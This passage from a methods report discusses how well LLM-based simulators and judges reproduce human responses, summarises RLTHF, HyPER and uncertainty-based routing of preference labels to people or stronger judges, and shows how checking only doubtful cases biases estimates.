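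The fine-tuned simulator was also uneven across groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 for reproducing how this ability varied with traits such as age and scepticism, but 0.40 among conservatives. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 215 of the respondents were conservative, and the interval for their score runs from 0.00 to 0.65. A random 5% sample would include about 11 conservatives, which is very little to learn from. Recruiting more of them for the pilot would be an obvious remedy.

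### Sending the doubtful cases to people

All these calculations assume that the cases people label are chosen at random. If a judge is reliable on most cases, having people check the easy ones seems wasteful. Several studies have tried sending only the difficult cases to people, but those studies concern assistants, not simulated people.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, worked with pairs of assistant replies and pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method has four steps:

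1. GPT-4o chooses the better text in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those choices and then scores the same pairs.
3. People label some of the pairs where the reward model barely supports GPT-4o's choice or contradicts it. Where it contradicts GPT-4o most strongly, the program simply reverses the choice.
4. The reward model trains again on the human labels, which count several times over, and on the machine labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats from the scoring step.

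With human labels for 6% of the assistant data, the reward model's agreement with people rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and each label improved agreement about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, and each label improved it 5 times as much as a label on a random pair.

Xu and colleagues then used the improved labels to train models with DPO. Against a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, the resulting models had win rates of 58.1% for assistant replies and 62.3% for summaries. Models trained entirely on human labels had slightly lower win rates, at 55.7% and 60.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the winners, so the evidence that partial human labelling beats full human labelling comes from an LLM judge.

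*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HyPER, which uses a second model to predict how well a reward model will perform when trained on a given mix of human and machine labels. The second model learned from 10,000 pairs that had both kinds of label. Reward models trained on the mixes it chose scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench, a test of reward models, than those trained on either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends uncertain cases to a stronger LLM judge instead of a person. This takes less computing than sending every case to the judge, but it can't correct a bias that the judge shares with the reward model.

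The first problem with applying these methods to simulated people is that a judge can be consistently wrong. Suppose it always marks simulated job seekers as unrealistic when they apply without the formal qualifications, although real people often do this. A reward model trained on its choices will learn this rule and apply it with high confidence, so these cases will not reach a human rater. *RLTHF* includes a human check of cases that look easy, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data, which is fewer than ten labels for 10,000 pairs.

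The second problem is that people may find the difficult cases difficult too. A rater deciding whether a particular payroll clerk would accept a low offer may have no better idea than the LLM judge. This is less of a problem when raters compare an assistant's replies, because the developers want to know which reply people prefer, and the raters' answer is therefore right more or less by definition.

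Selecting the doubtful cases for human checking also distorts the rectified estimate unless researchers correct for it. Suppose the judge in the labour market example is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 actions, and its approval rate is 40 points too high for those and 7.5 points too high for the other 800. Overall it is 14 points too high, as before. If people checked only the doubtful actions, the researcher would subtract 40 points instead of 14 and report an approval rate of 40% instead of 66%. To avoid this, researchers can have people check a random sample from each group and weight the two results by group size. The sample from the doubtful group can be larger.
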